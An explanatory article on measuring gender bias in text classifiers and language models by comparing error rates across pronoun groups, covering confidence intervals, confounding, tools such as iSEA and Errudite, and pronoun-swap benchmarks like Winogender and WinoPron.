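# Testing language models for gender bias by comparing error rates across pronoun groups

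## Error rates, pronoun groups and confidence intervals

A pronoun-group test is a simple check for gender bias in a language model. A tester sorts hand-labelled texts by the pronouns they contain and counts how often the model gets the label wrong in each group. Explaining a difference between groups is much harder than measuring it. If the model errs more on texts with *she* than on texts with *he*, it may handle writing about women worse than writing about men. But the extra errors may also be an accident of which texts are in the test set, or the *she* texts may be harder for reasons unrelated to gender.

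### What counts as an error

A text classifier is a program that assigns a text one category from a fixed list. In sentiment analysis, the task used in the best-documented pronoun-group test, the categories are usually positive, neutral and negative. Annotators for *Negativity Spreads Faster* (2022), a study of political tweets, counted a tweet as positive if it expressed happiness or praised somebody or something, and as neutral if it gave facts or news or advertised. *SemEval-2017 Task 4* (2019), the report on a public contest in Twitter sentiment analysis, gives "Apple releases a new update of its OS" as an example of a neutral tweet.

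A text's human label is the category that a person picks for it. An error is a text for which the classifier's label differs from the human label, and a group's error rate is the share of its texts that are errors. *iSEA* (Yuan, Vig and Rajani, 2022) gives each text a score of 1 if the two labels differ and 0 if they match. The error rate is then the average score, so statistical methods for averages can be applied to it.

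The average error rate loses information because it counts every kind of mistake equally. A classifier with three categories can be wrong in six ways, and labelling a neutral tweet negative counts the same as labelling a negative one positive. Two groups could have identical error rates even if the model's mistakes lean negative for one and positive for the other, and comparing error rates would not reveal this difference. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, similarly criticizes summary metrics in general because a single number can hide which kind of mistake a classifier makes.

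Human labels are not ground truth either, because they depend on what the annotators were asked to judge and because annotators disagree. In the SemEval data, an Arabic tweet about refugees facing difficulties is weakly negative overall but neutral toward refugees. In *Negativity Spreads Faster*, 9% of the tweets from Greece, 7% of those from the UK and 3% of those from Spain received a positive label from one annotator and a negative label from another. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) repeated labelling tasks from 14 political science studies with language models, and the models agreed with people more where people agreed more with each other. So part of any error rate is disagreement that a second human would have produced too. If texts with *she* are more often ambiguous, their error rate will tend to be higher even for a model that treats every pronoun alike.

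### Sorting texts by pronoun

iSEA is an interactive tool for finding the kinds of text on which a language model errs, and it supplies some useful vocabulary. A subpopulation is the part of a test set that meets a stated condition, such as all texts containing "delicious". A concept is a list of related words that the tester treats as one feature: "delicious", "tasty" and "yummy", say, or "she", "her" and "hers". A pronoun group is the subpopulation of texts containing at least one word from a pronoun concept. Yuan and colleagues record only whether a concept appears in a text. A tweet with one "her" in passing therefore counts exactly as much as a tweet that is about a woman from start to finish.

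English third-person pronouns change form with their grammatical role, or case. *Do They Understand Them?* (Tang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) lists the forms of many pronouns, but four of those pronouns are enough here.

| Case | he | she | they | xe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominative (subject of a verb) | he | she | they | xe |
| Accusative (object) | him | her | them | xem |
| Dependent possessive (before a noun) | his | her | their | xyr |
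| Independent possessive (standing alone) | his | hers | theirs | xyrs |
| Reflexive | himself | herself | themself, themselves | xemself |

*Xe* and *ze* are neopronouns, which are newer gender-neutral pronouns. Tang and colleagues note that neopronouns are rare in the text that models learn from, and that models often split them into fragments. A tester who collects ordinary tweets may find hardly any neopronouns.

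*They* causes a different problem because it can be singular or plural. Writers use singular *they*, *them* and *their* for one person who uses that pronoun or whose gender is unknown or unstated. The same words also refer to several people or things. Matching words against a list doesn't separate these uses, so a group built on *they* and *them* mixes texts about non-binary people with texts about crowds and objects. Lists can also omit relevant words. The concept "she, her, hers" leaves out *herself*, so a text whose only pronoun is *herself* falls outside the female group.

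Much of the research on pronouns and language models deals with a different failure, misgendering, where a model uses the wrong words for a person. *Agree to Disagree?* (Subramonian, Gautam and colleagues, 2025) compares ways of measuring it. A sentiment classifier doesn't write pronouns, so a pronoun-group test measures only whether its labels are less accurate when certain pronouns are present.

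### From an error rate to an interval

The running example uses invented data for a sentiment classifier and 1,600 labelled texts, each in only one pronoun group. The classifier errs on 105 of the 300 texts with female pronouns (35%), 196 of the 700 with male pronouns (28%) and 174 of the 600 with *they* or *them* (29%). An error gap is one group's error rate minus another's, in percentage points, so the gap between the female and male groups is 7 points.

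The tester wants to know how often the classifier errs on texts with female pronouns in general, not only on the 300 in the test set. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats test items as a random draw from a much larger, unseen population. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for such calculations, likewise treats an evaluation as an experiment with a noisy result. Another random draw of 300 texts would almost certainly give an error rate other than 35%. Sampling error is the difference between the measured rate and the true rate caused by chance in which texts were drawn.

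The standard error measures how large sampling error typically is. Each text has a score of 0 or 1, and if the true error rate is *p*, the variance of a single score is *p*(1 − *p*). Averaging *n* independent scores divides the variance by *n*. The standard error is the square root of the result:

standard error = √( *p*(1 − *p*) / *n* )

The true error rate is unknown, so the tester uses the measured one. For the female group, that gives 0.35 × 0.65 = 0.2275. Dividing by 300 gives about 0.00076, and taking the square root gives a standard error of about 0.0275, or 2.75 percentage points. Because of the square root, halving the standard error requires four times as many texts. In a fictional example from Miller, a model's score has a standard error of 3.2 points on 164 coding questions and 0.7 points on 5,000 mathematics questions.

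For reasonably large samples, the measured rate falls within 1.96 standard errors of the true rate about 95% of the time. The simple 95% confidence interval, called the Wald interval, is therefore the measured rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. For the female group, 1.96 × 2.75 is about 5.4 points, so the interval runs from 29.6% to 40.4%.

| Pronoun group (invented data) | Texts | Errors | Error rate | Standard error | Simple 95% interval |
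|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Female | 300 | 105 | 35% | 2.8 points | 29.6% to 40.4% |
| Male | 700 | 196 | 28% | 1.7 points | 24.7% to 31.3% |
| *They* or *them* | 600 | 174 | 29% | 1.9 points | 25.4% to 32.6% |

The female group has the widest interval mainly because it has the fewest texts. Its interval overlaps with the male one between 29.6% and 31.3%. Yuan and colleagues describe the same pattern in their Twitter example, where the female rate is higher but the intervals overlap.

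The simple interval can be very inaccurate for small groups. Its formula also assumes that the texts are independent, but forty tweets by one person are not. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the standard error was about three times the simple one once he accounted for questions sharing a passage.

### What the 95% refers to

The 95% confidence interval in the female row runs from 29.6% to 40.4%, and the 95% describes how often the method captures the true error rate over many repeated samples. If the true rate is 33%, and a tester draws a thousand fresh sets of 300 texts and computes an interval from each, the intervals will vary a little and roughly 950 of them will contain 33%. The share of intervals that contain the true value is the method's coverage, and a good 95% method has coverage close to 95%. Any one interval either contains the true rate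 or doesn't, as Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) insist in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, so the 95% isn't the probability that the true rate lies between 29.6% and 40.4%. To attach a probability to one particular interval, a tester needs further assumptions about which error rates were plausible before seeing the data.

If two independent studies of the same quantity have equal standard errors, the first study's 95% confidence interval has only an 83% chance of containing the second study's estimate. The chance is below 95% because both estimates are subject to random error.

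Few people interpret confidence intervals correctly. Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, reviewed 55 studies of how researchers, students and professionals interpret such results. In one study, 562 Dutch students and researchers judged six statements about a 95% interval, all deliberately false. About 2% rejected all six, and experience made no real difference. Other researchers have criticised the questionnaire, so the 2% may understate how many people understand intervals, but studies with other questions also found high error rates.

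### The null hypothesis and the p-value

Significance tests are closely related to confidence intervals. A test starts from a null hypothesis, usually that there is no difference. For pronoun groups, the null hypothesis is that the classifier's true error rate is the same in both groups, so any measured gap is due to chance. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as far from the null hypothesis's prediction as the observed one, if the null hypothesis and every other assumption in the calculation were true. By convention, researchers call a result significant if the p-value is 0.05 or less. A non-significant difference is one that chance could readily produce if the true rates were equal.

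Two of the American Statistical Association's principles in *The ASA's Statement on p-Values* (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016) are that a p-value does not measure the probability that the null hypothesis is true, and that it does not measure the size or importance of an effect. Greenland and colleagues give an example of two trials that both find a difference of exactly 3. The p-value is 0.13 in the trial with a standard error of 2 and 0.003 in the trial with a standard error of 1, so only the more precise trial's result is called "significant".

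A 95% interval contains the values that a test at the 0.05 level would not reject. The invented female group had a measured rate of 35%. A test of the hypothesis that the true rate is 32% gives a p-value of about 0.28, so 32% is inside the interval. For a true rate of 25%, the p-value is about 0.0003, so 25% is well outside. An interval gives the results of many tests at once and, unlike a single p-value, shows how large or small the true rate could plausibly be.

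These statistics also depend on assumptions other than the null hypothesis. Greenland and colleagues stress that a small p-value may mean that the null hypothesis is false, that the sampling wasn't random, or that someone chose to report the comparison because its p-value was small.

### Two meanings of "bias"

Hellström, Dignum and Bensch (2020) found so many meanings of "bias" in the research literature that they drew up a taxonomy of them in *Bias in Machine Learning*. Pronoun tests mostly need two of these meanings.

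*A Review of Fairness and A Practical Guide to Selecting Context-Appropriate Fairness* (2024) follows an international standard in defining bias as a "systematic difference in the treatment" of some objects, people or groups compared with others. Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues (2022) explain in *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* that US law distinguishes disparate treatment from disparate impact. Disparate treatment means treating a person less favourably than similar people because of a protected trait such as sex. Disparate impact means that a seemingly neutral rule harms one group disproportionately. An error gap between pronoun groups in real text looks more like evidence of disparate impact, since it can show that a model makes more mistakes for one group without showing that the pronoun caused them.

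In the phrase "a biased estimate", "biased" means systematically wrong. *How to Shift Bias* gives the textbook definition of bias as the average value an estimator would produce minus the quantity it is supposed to estimate. Suppose a tester collects texts with female pronouns only from celebrity feuds, where sarcasm is common and classifiers do badly. The measured error rate for that group will be too high on average, and collecting more texts from the same feuds will only narrow the confidence interval around the wrong value.

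A measured gap in error rates between pronoun groups can come from an unfair classifier or from a biased estimate of a fair one. Confidence intervals and p-values account only for random error, so they don't correct for bias from a skewed test set.

Some testers compare error rates across pronoun groups in real text, because that is where a model's mistakes will affect people. Others change only the pronoun in a text, so that nothing else can explain a change in the model's output. A third group first wants to know whether pronouns measure gender at all, since a precise error rate for *she* may reveal little about how a model treats women.

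## Comparing pronoun groups in real text

Most collections of labelled text don't record anyone's gender, so a tester can't directly compare a classifier's errors on women and men. Testers can use pronouns instead, because English writers nearly always use one when they refer to a person more than once. In *Bias in Bios*, De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) collected 397,340 online biographies covering 28 occupations and inferred each person's likely gender from the pronouns. People often write such biographies themselves, in the third person, so they often choose the pronoun.

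De-Arteaga and colleagues trained classifiers to guess a person's occupation from their biography. They then compared how often the classifiers were right about women and about men, such as the shares of female and male nurses recognised as nurses. In occupations with few women, the classifiers recognised a smaller share of women than of men, and in occupations with many women, a larger share. The correlation between women's share of an occupation and their recognition rate minus men's was 0.82 to 0.86, depending on the classifier. When the researchers deleted first names, gendered pronouns and titles such as "Mr" from every biography, the correlation fell only to between 0.71 and 0.74.

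This result is the best argument for testing on real text. Biographies of women and men differ in more than their pronouns, and those other differences can affect a classifier's output. Comparing real biographies catches the resulting errors, which a test that changes only the pronoun would miss, but it also counts some errors that have nothing to do with gender.

Tests on real text also show the errors that users will meet. Suppose a newspaper uses the classifier from the running example to count negative tweets about politicians, and its error rates on negative tweets are also 35% for women and 28% for men. If each group receives 1,000 negative tweets, the classifier finds 650 about the women and 720 about the men. Ignoring other tweets that the classifier wrongly labels negative, the newspaper would report that the men receive 11% more negative tweets, although both groups receive the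 same number. In *Automatic Classifiers Underdetect Emotions Expressed by Men*, Smirnov, Aroyehun and colleagues (2026) did a similar calculation for sentiment and emotion classifiers, using the gender of each post's author instead of pronouns. The possible distortion exceeded 10% for 48% of the combinations of classifier and mood that they examined.

Finally, the comparison is cheap. A tester who already has labelled texts and the classifier's output needs only a few word lists.

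### How iSEA searches for errors

Yuan and colleagues designed iSEA for people who don't know in advance where a model fails. The tool lists groups of texts with high error rates, and the user then looks into the causes and defines further groups to test other ideas.

iSEA describes groups by tokens, concepts and high-level features. A token is a single word or a run of two or three words, such as "want to be". A high-level feature is a property of the whole text, such as its length. iSEA divides high-level features into low, medium and high at the 10th and 90th percentiles, so a text with "high" length is among the longest tenth of the test set.

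The automatic search relies mainly on tokens and has four steps:

1. iSEA trains a random forest to predict which texts the classifier gets wrong. A random forest is a collection of decision trees, each of which sorts texts through a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a text contains "island".
2. It discards every token that didn't help the forest's predictions. Fewer than 500 tokens usually remain.
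3. It calculates the error rate of each group that a remaining feature or combination of features defines. It keeps only groups that contain at least 5% of the test set and have a higher error rate than the test set as a whole.
4. It tests whether the difference from the overall error rate is significant and computes a 95% confidence interval for the group's own rate.

In the running example, the classifier makes 475 errors on 1,600 texts, an overall rate of 29.7%, and the 5% threshold is 80 texts. The female group, at 35%, would meet both conditions. The male group and the *they* group have error rates below 29.7%, so neither would appear on the list. A group of 20 texts with neopronouns would not appear either, even if the classifier got all 20 wrong, so users who care about a small group have to define it themselves. In practice, the search would treat *she* and *her* as separate tokens,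 and each would have to reach 80 texts by itself.

iSEA computes its intervals by bootstrapping, which replaces the standard error formula with repeated simulation. For the female group, a computer would draw 300 texts at random from the group's own 300, returning each text before drawing the next, so that some texts appear several times and others not at all. It would record the error rate and repeat the procedure thousands of times. In the simplest version, the middle 95% of the recorded rates form the interval. Here that gives roughly 30% to 40%, almost the same as the Wald interval. Yuan and colleagues write that a smaller range means greater statistical significance, which isn't quite right. A narrow interval means a precise estimate, and a tester can measure very precisely that a group's error rate is no different from anyone else's.

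To look into the causes of errors, the user can read the texts in a group and view their SHAP values, which estimate how strongly each word pushed the model towards or away from a category. In another part of the screen, the user can build a concept by typing in a list of words. iSEA then displays the size and error rate of the matching group, so the user can compare several concepts.

### The gender case

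The gender example uses a real model and real tweets in a hypothetical scenario. Bob, a product manager with no technical background, wants to use twitter-roberta-base-sentiment in a product. This freely available model labels tweets as negative, neutral or positive. Bob wants to know where it makes mistakes before anyone relies on it.

Bob starts with the automatic list, which includes tweets containing "isis". The model's training tweets date from 2013 to 2016, and few of them mention the group. Its test tweets date from 2017. The SHAP values show that "isis" pushes the model strongly towards "negative". Bob reads the tweets and finds that several are neutral news reports, so he concludes that the model has learned a misleading association. He also finds that "kim jong un" never occurs in the training tweets, which may explain why the model tends to label tweets about Kim neutral.

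Bob then notices that the model does badly on tweets with a high percentage of pronouns, and he wonders whether its performance depends on gender. He builds three concepts, for female pronouns, male pronouns and what Yuan and colleagues call "a non-binary or plural pronoun". The three groups differ in size. The female group has a higher error rate, but the 95% confidence intervals overlap. Yuan and colleagues infer that the difference is not significant, although such intervals can overlap even when a difference is significant. They conclude that further analysis may be necessary to assess gender bias more rigorously.

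Yuan and colleagues show the three groups in a picture but give no group sizes, error rates or interval limits in the text, so a reader can't check the calculation from the text. They did publish iSEA's code and processed data, so the analysis can be repeated. The scenario also stops earlier for pronouns than for "isis". Bob doesn't read the misclassified tweets with female pronouns or check whether *she* and *her* pushed the model towards the wrong label, so the example measures a difference without investigating its cause.

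Practitioners seem to want such comparisons. Yuan and colleagues held 45-minute interviews with three research engineers who specialised in language processing, while the engineers used iSEA on the Twitter data. When asked which concepts would be most useful to test, all three named concepts related to bias, such as race or gender. Two also suspected that some of the human labels were wrong. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that three interviews provide limited support for general conclusions.

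Yuan and colleagues also acknowledge that matching words ignores context. In their example, "This is not her best work" shares most of its words with a sentence that recommends something as her best, but expresses the opposite opinion. Both sentences contain a female pronoun, so both would be in the female group. They accept that their automatic rules don't reveal why a model errs, but argue that the rules are still valuable because they help people find texts that deserve a closer look. This is a reasonable defence of a first check, provided that somebody then examines those texts.

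### Errudite and later tools

In *Errudite*, published three years before iSEA, Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues (2019) criticised how researchers usually studied a model's errors. In ten papers they surveyed, researchers had sorted 50 to 200 errors by hand, often less than 5% of the model's total. Wu and colleagues thought these samples were too small and the categories too vague.

They tested the second complaint on ten people who had built question-answering systems. Each participant tried to reproduce a published paper's category of "imprecise boundaries", meaning answers that start or end in slightly the wrong place. On average, participants rated the accuracy of their versions 4.8 out of 5, but the versions contained anywhere from 13.8% to 45.2% of the model's errors. One participant allowed an answer to be off by up to two words at either end, while another required a high overlap with the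 right answer. "Texts with female pronouns" sounds more precise than "imprecise boundaries", but two testers could easily disagree about whether it includes *herself*, or a tweet that mentions both a woman and a man.

Errudite's solution is a query language in which users write exact definitions, such as "longer than 20 tokens" instead of "long". The tool then applies the definition to the whole test set, including texts that the model got right. Wu and colleagues show why this matters with one question-answering model. When a passage contained several names of the right kind, the model answered 79% of questions exactly right, compared with 68% of all questions, so these passages were easier than average. Several participants had believed that the model often picked the wrong name in such passages, and 192 errors did fit this description.

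The same mistake is easy to make with pronouns. In the running example, the classifier has a higher error rate on texts with female pronouns, but it makes more errors on texts with male pronouns (196, compared with 105). A tester who looked only at the error counts might conclude that the classifier performs worse on texts with male pronouns.

Yuan and colleagues object that Errudite's users must learn a new language and know enough about the model to write useful queries. iSEA requires neither, but its definitions are cruder. Errudite can also edit texts to test a suspected cause. When Wu and colleagues removed the rival name from the 192 passages, the model switched to the right answer in 48% of cases, so rival names caused some of the errors even though they didn't make the passages harder overall.

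*SEAL* (Rajani, Liang and colleagues, 2022) automates more of the work. It takes the texts that a model handles worst, groups similar ones together, and asks a language model to name each group. On Yelp reviews, where one model was 95% accurate overall, SEAL found that it was 90% accurate on 574 reviews of clubs and 72% accurate on 11 reviews of waterfront businesses. SEAL also found groups with names such as "trashy movies" in which the human labels were positive. Many of these labels were wrong and the model was right. SEAL is less suitable for gender, though, because Rajani and colleagues didn't test its naming step on tasks that depend on function words, which include pronouns.

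Hugging Face's disaggregators package, described in Argilla's *Add bias-equality features to datasets with disaggregators*, has ready-made groups for "she_her", "he_him" and "they_them". It assigns texts to groups by matching words, and a text can be in several groups at once. In Argilla's demonstration, which uses age and gender groups, the package tags a Reuters story about Mexico's central bank as "child", "youth" and "male". The ready-made word lists save time, but a tester still has to check which texts they match.

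Gender is at least an easy topic for this kind of sorting. In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025) trained programs to recognise groups of online comments from a limited number of human-checked examples. A few hundred examples were enough to recognise comments in the "female" group accurately, but recognition of groups based on readers' reactions, such as "disagree", sometimes barely improved with almost a thousand. They suggest that groups of comments that share similar words are easier to identify.

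### Large language models as classifiers

Bob's scenario involves a model built for sentiment analysis, but many people now classify text by giving a general-purpose large language model (LLM) a list of categories and asking it to choose one. The comparison between groups works the same way for an LLM, because it requires only the model's labels and the human ones.

Researchers still use *Bias in Bios* for this purpose. *Bi-directional Bias Attribution* (2026) tested Llama 3.1 on naming people's occupations from a smaller version of the data set. The model was right for 76.4% of the biographies labelled female and 69.2% of those labelled male, so its error rate was about 7 points higher for men. The gaps within occupations were much larger, with a root mean square (a kind of average that ignores direction) of 28.5 points. Large gaps within occupations can evidently cancel out in part, leaving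 a moderate overall gap.

*Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers* (2026) covers 16 open LLMs and 30,000 of the biographies, but it measures how much the mix of occupations that a model predicts for women differs from the mix it predicts for men. This measure doesn't require correct labels, but it isn't an error gap. The actual mix of occupations in the data differs between women and men, so even a perfect classifier would produce a difference.

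Smirnov and colleagues tested nine LLMs and several older classifiers, including a Twitter sentiment model closely related to Bob's, on 1.7 million posts from TalkLife, a site where people tag their own posts with a mood. The researchers counted two kinds of mistake separately: calling a negative post positive (or the reverse), and calling an emotional post neutral. All nine LLMs made both kinds more often on posts by men. Human readers also did worse with men's writing in a separate data set, where the majority of five readers misjudged the emotion in 23.4% of men's texts and 18.2% of women's. Part of the gap may therefore come from how men express emotion or how people read it, rather than from anything peculiar to LLMs.

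These results group texts by who wrote them, so they don't contradict the higher female error rate in the iSEA example. If a woman tweets about her brother, Smirnov and colleagues count the tweet as female, while a pronoun-group test would probably count it as male. Their method also requires knowing each writer's gender, which most test sets don't record. Even on TalkLife, where users can describe themselves as non-binary, the researchers included only women and men because the other groups had too few posts.

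*"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue and Vance, 2026) compares LLM error rates on comments with different numbers of second-person words, such as *you*. It examines 1.25 million comments on news articles, which crowd workers had rated for toxicity. The main analysis covers comments that fewer than half of the raters called toxic, so every "toxic" label from an LLM counts as an error. Claude Haiku 5.5 made this error on 12.1% of comments without a second-person word and 50.9% of comments with four or more.

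Yue and Vance ruled out several other explanations for this large gap. Longer comments contain more pronouns and might also be more offensive, but the error rate rose with the number of second-person words even among comments of similar length. It also rose among comments that no rater had called toxic or insulting. Comments that address someone might be harder to judge, so Yue and Vance compared single human raters with the majority of the other raters. The single raters' error rate rose only from 5.9% to 10.0%. When Yue and Vance changed the pronouns in the comments, Haiku wrongly flagged fewer of them.

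Yue and Vance's method improves on iSEA's in two ways that someone testing for gender bias could copy. First, they counted how often the words occurred instead of only recording whether they did, which revealed a steady increase that a yes-or-no feature would have obscured. Second, they used a human benchmark, which gave some idea of how large a gap to expect from the difficulty of the texts alone.

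### A recipe for pronoun groups

A tester can build pronoun groups with a short script or a tool such as iSEA. The most important decisions come before the counting, and the tester should write them down before looking at any error rates, to avoid the temptation to adjust the pronoun lists until a gap appears or disappears.

1. Write the word lists. Each list needs every form of its pronoun, including easily forgotten ones such as *herself* and *themself*. Neopronouns should have a list of their own. Contractions such as *she's* and *he'll* belong on the lists too, as they did on Yue and Vance's list for *you*.

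2. Fix the matching rules. The script must match whole words, or it will find *he* inside *the* and *her* inside *there*. It should ignore capital letters and treat straight and curly apostrophes alike. The tester also has to decide whether usernames, hashtags and quoted text count. One of the engineers whom Yuan and colleagues interviewed wanted iSEA to accept regular expressions, which are search patterns that can express such rules.

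3. Decide what to do with texts that match two lists. A tweet such as "She told him to leave" contains one pronoun from each. Putting it in both groups adds the same result to both error rates, which pulls them together. *GeBioToolkit* (2019) describes another solution, which is to give each Wikipedia biography the gender of its most frequent pronoun. In an earlier test of this rule on 500 articles, it was right every time it gave an answer, and it gave none for the 12 articles without pronouns. But a biography has one main subject, while a tweet often has none or two. For short texts it is safer to leave mixed cases out of the main comparison, report how many there were, and check whether including them changes the result.

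4. Count the texts and the errors in each group. The tester should report both numbers as well as the percentage, so that others can recompute the intervals. It also helps to count each kind of mistake separately, as Smirnov and colleagues did.

5. Compute an interval for each error rate. The Wald formula or a simple bootstrap will do for large groups of unrelated texts. If many texts come from the same source, the bootstrap should draw whole sources instead of single texts. Yue and Vance, for example, drew whole news articles together with their comments.

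6. Read the errors. The tester should read a random sample from each group, and preferably some texts that the classifier got right.

Reading the misclassified texts can change how a gap in error rates should be interpreted. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) reports that an LLM called GLM wrongly labelled 10.4% of harmless statements about Black people as hateful, compared with at most 3.6% for other groups. The gap came from only 13 errors, eight of which were statements in which people used a reclaimed slur about their own group. The test set included such statements for only some groups.

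Wrong human labels can have a similar effect. In the running example, suppose the tester reads all 105 errors in the female group and finds that the classifier was right in 21 of them and the human label was wrong. Correcting those labels leaves 84 errors in 300 texts, or 28%, which is the male group's rate. But the tester also needs to check the male group's 196 errors and the texts in both groups that counted as correct, because some of those labels may be wrong too.

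## Changing only the pronoun

Even if every human label in the running example is correct, the 7-point gap may have nothing to do with gender. Texts with *she* and texts with *he* may also differ in topic, tone, or the mix of positive, neutral and negative texts, and any of these can change a classifier's error rate. Supporters of pronoun swaps conclude that testers must change only the pronoun to measure its effect.

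### A gap with no effect of gender

Suppose the classifier errs on 40% of neutral texts and 20% of other texts, regardless of pronoun. Suppose also that 75% of the texts with female pronouns are neutral, compared with 40% of those with male pronouns and 45% of those with *they* or *them*.

| Pronoun group (invented data) | Neutral texts | Errors on these | Other texts | Errors on these | Overall error rate |
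|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Female | 225 | 90 (40%) | 75 | 15 (20%) | 35% |
| Male | 280 | 112 (40%) | 420 | 84 (20%) | 28% |
| *They* or *them* | 270 | 108 (40%) | 330 | 66 (20%) | 29% |

These error rates are the same as in the running example, even though the classifier treats every pronoun alike. Statisticians call this confounding. A third factor, here the label, is correlated with both the pronoun and the errors, which creates a gap that the pronoun didn't cause. Collecting more texts wouldn't remove the gap.

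### Comparing within each label

One remedy is to compare the groups' error rates separately for neutral texts and for other texts, which makes the gap in the table disappear. A tester who wants a single number can use the same mix of labels in every group. If half the texts in each group were neutral, each group's error rate would be 30%.

Czarnowska, Vyas and Shah (2021) list "equalized odds" among the prominent examples of group fairness in *Quantifying Social Biases in NLP*. It requires a two-category classifier to have the same true positive and false positive rates in every group. Testing for it therefore means comparing texts that share a correct answer, as De-Arteaga and colleagues did when they compared female nurses with male nurses.

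In *Choose Your Lenses*, Orgad and Belinkov (2022) show how much the mix of labels can matter. They trained a classifier on *Bias in Bios* and tested it on the original test set and on two versions with equal numbers of women and men in every occupation, one made by leaving out some biographies and the other by repeating some. They then measured how closely the gender gaps correlated with women's share of each occupation. For the share of people whose occupation the classifier recognised, the correlation was 0.78 on the original set and 0.75 on both balanced versions. For precision (for example, the share of "nurse" labels that are correct), it was 0.63 on the original set, 0.64 with repeats and 0.38 with omissions. The precision gaps themselves almost disappeared on both balanced versions. Recognition rates are calculated only from people who have the occupation, so the balance between occupations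 affects them little. Precision also depends on how many people from other occupations are in the test set.

Comparing within labels only partly solves the problem, because texts with the same label can still differ in other ways. Neutral tweets about women might come mostly from celebrity news, and neutral tweets about men from sports reports. The tester could also divide the texts by topic, but the groups soon become too small. The running example has only 75 non-neutral texts with female pronouns, and the simple 95% interval for their 20% error rate already runs from 11% to 29%. The tester would also have to think of every relevant difference and record it.

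### How a swap isolates the pronoun

A pronoun swap is a pair of texts identical except for the pronoun, such as "She missed the train again" and "He missed the train again". Both versions have the same topic, tone and length, and they also match on features that nobody recorded. If a classifier always gives the same text the same label but labels these two differently, the pronoun must be the reason.

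Czarnowska and colleagues call this approach counterfactual fairness because it compares a person in the actual world with the same person in an imagined world where they belong to a different group. Testers can create the pairs by editing real texts or by filling in a template, which is a sentence with a gap for the pronoun. Sabir, Kängsepp and Sharma (2026) use templates in *The Confidence Trap*, arguing that only the gender word varies.

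Swaps also solve the problem of rare neopronouns, because a tester can put *xe* into as many sentences as *he*.

### The Equity Evaluation Corpus

Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2018) applied this method to sentiment analysis in *Examining Gender and Race Bias in Two Hundred Sentiment Analysis Systems*. They wrote 11 templates, seven of which include an emotion word, and filled them with first names or with matched phrases such as *she*/*he* and *my sister*/*my brother*. The resulting 8,640 sentences make up the Equity Evaluation Corpus.

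Kiritchenko and Mohammad tested 219 entries to a contest in which systems scored tweets from 0 to 1 for how strongly they expressed an emotion or how positive they were. The contestants also had to run their systems on the corpus, but learned what it was only after the contest. For each entry, the researchers compared 1,584 pairs of scores with a paired t-test, which checks whether the average difference within pairs could plausibly be zero. They used a very strict significance threshold because they ran 438 tests.

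Most entries consistently scored sentences about one gender higher. Of the 36 that rated how positive a sentence was, 22 gave higher scores to sentences about women, nine gave higher scores to sentences about men, and five showed no significant difference. For fear, 23 of 46 entries scored sentences about men higher and 12 scored sentences about women higher. The differences were small, averaging 0.03 or less among the entries with a significant difference, although the largest difference for a single pair was 0.34.

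The corpus can show that a system treats two versions of a sentence differently, but not which version it gets wrong, because the sentences have no human scores to compare with. These results therefore aren't error gaps. Most of the sentence pairs also swap nouns rather than pronouns, since *she* and *he* are only one of the ten matched pairs of phrases.

### Winogender, WinoBias and WinoPron

Several other swap tests use coreference resolution, the task of working out who or what a pronoun refers to. Rudinger, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) introduced one called Winogender in *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution*. In one of its templates, a paramedic performed CPR on a passenger even though she knew it was too late, so "she" must be the paramedic. In the matching template, the paramedic performed CPR on the passenger even though she was already dead, so "she" must be the passenger. Replacing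 *she* with *he* or *they* doesn't change either answer. The set has 720 sentences covering 60 occupations. Ten crowd workers judged each sentence, and the majority chose the intended answer for 718.

The three computer systems that Rudinger and colleagues tested were much less consistent. The oldest type, which follows hand-written rules, gave different answers to the female and male versions of 68% of the pairs. A statistical system did so for 28% and a neural network for 13%. All three linked male pronouns to the occupation more often than female ones. Women made up 38.5% of managers in the United States, but none of the systems linked a female pronoun to a manager.

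Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2018) published WinoBias in another paper called *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution*. Each of its 3,160 sentences mentions two occupations, and the correct answer either fits a gender stereotype (a male developer) or contradicts it (a female developer). Zhao and colleagues measured accuracy with F1, a score out of 100 that combines the share of correct links a system finds with the share of its links that are correct. Three systems scored an average of 21.1 points higher when the answer fitted the stereotype. Adding training text with the genders reversed and using less biased word statistics almost eliminated the difference for the two systems that could be retrained.

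Good swaps are hard to write. In *WinoPron*, Gautam, Steuer and colleagues (2024) report that 89 of Winogender's 120 templates use a pronoun as a subject, like *she*, while only four use one as an object, like *him*. In 17% of the templates, swapping *he* for singular *they* also changes the verb, as when "he was" becomes "they were".

WinoPron has 120 templates for each of three grammatical cases and uses *he*, *she*, *they* and *xe* in each template, which gives 1,440 sentences. Gautam and colleagues had to throw out many drafts because *they* was ambiguous. If an adviser and a student discuss "their future", the future could belong to either or both. All nine systems they tested did worse on WinoPron than on Winogender, by about 10 points on average. One of the best systems was right for 94% of subject pronouns but only 82% of object pronouns, a larger difference than many gender gaps.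 A test that used *she* mostly as a subject and *him* mostly as an object could therefore show a gender gap caused only by grammar.

Gautam and colleagues also try to separate bias from lack of skill. They count a failure as bias only if the system solves the same pair of templates with at least one other pronoun. A system that fails with every pronoun may be unable to do the task.

### Results for current models

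These early systems are now obsolete, and many language models handle the basic task well. Tang and colleagues found that one model linked *he* to the right person 96.3% of the time, *she* 95.2% and *they* 98.2%, and exceeded 95% on most neopronouns.

Stereotypes still influence the answers. In *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking*, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026) ran ten bias tests on ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4. On their version of WinoBias, the models tended to link pronouns to stereotypical occupations. When the models had to choose between equally qualified job candidates, they mostly favoured women. Two well-known tests with direct questions about stereotypes detected almost no bias, because the models nearly always answered "unknown" or "equal".

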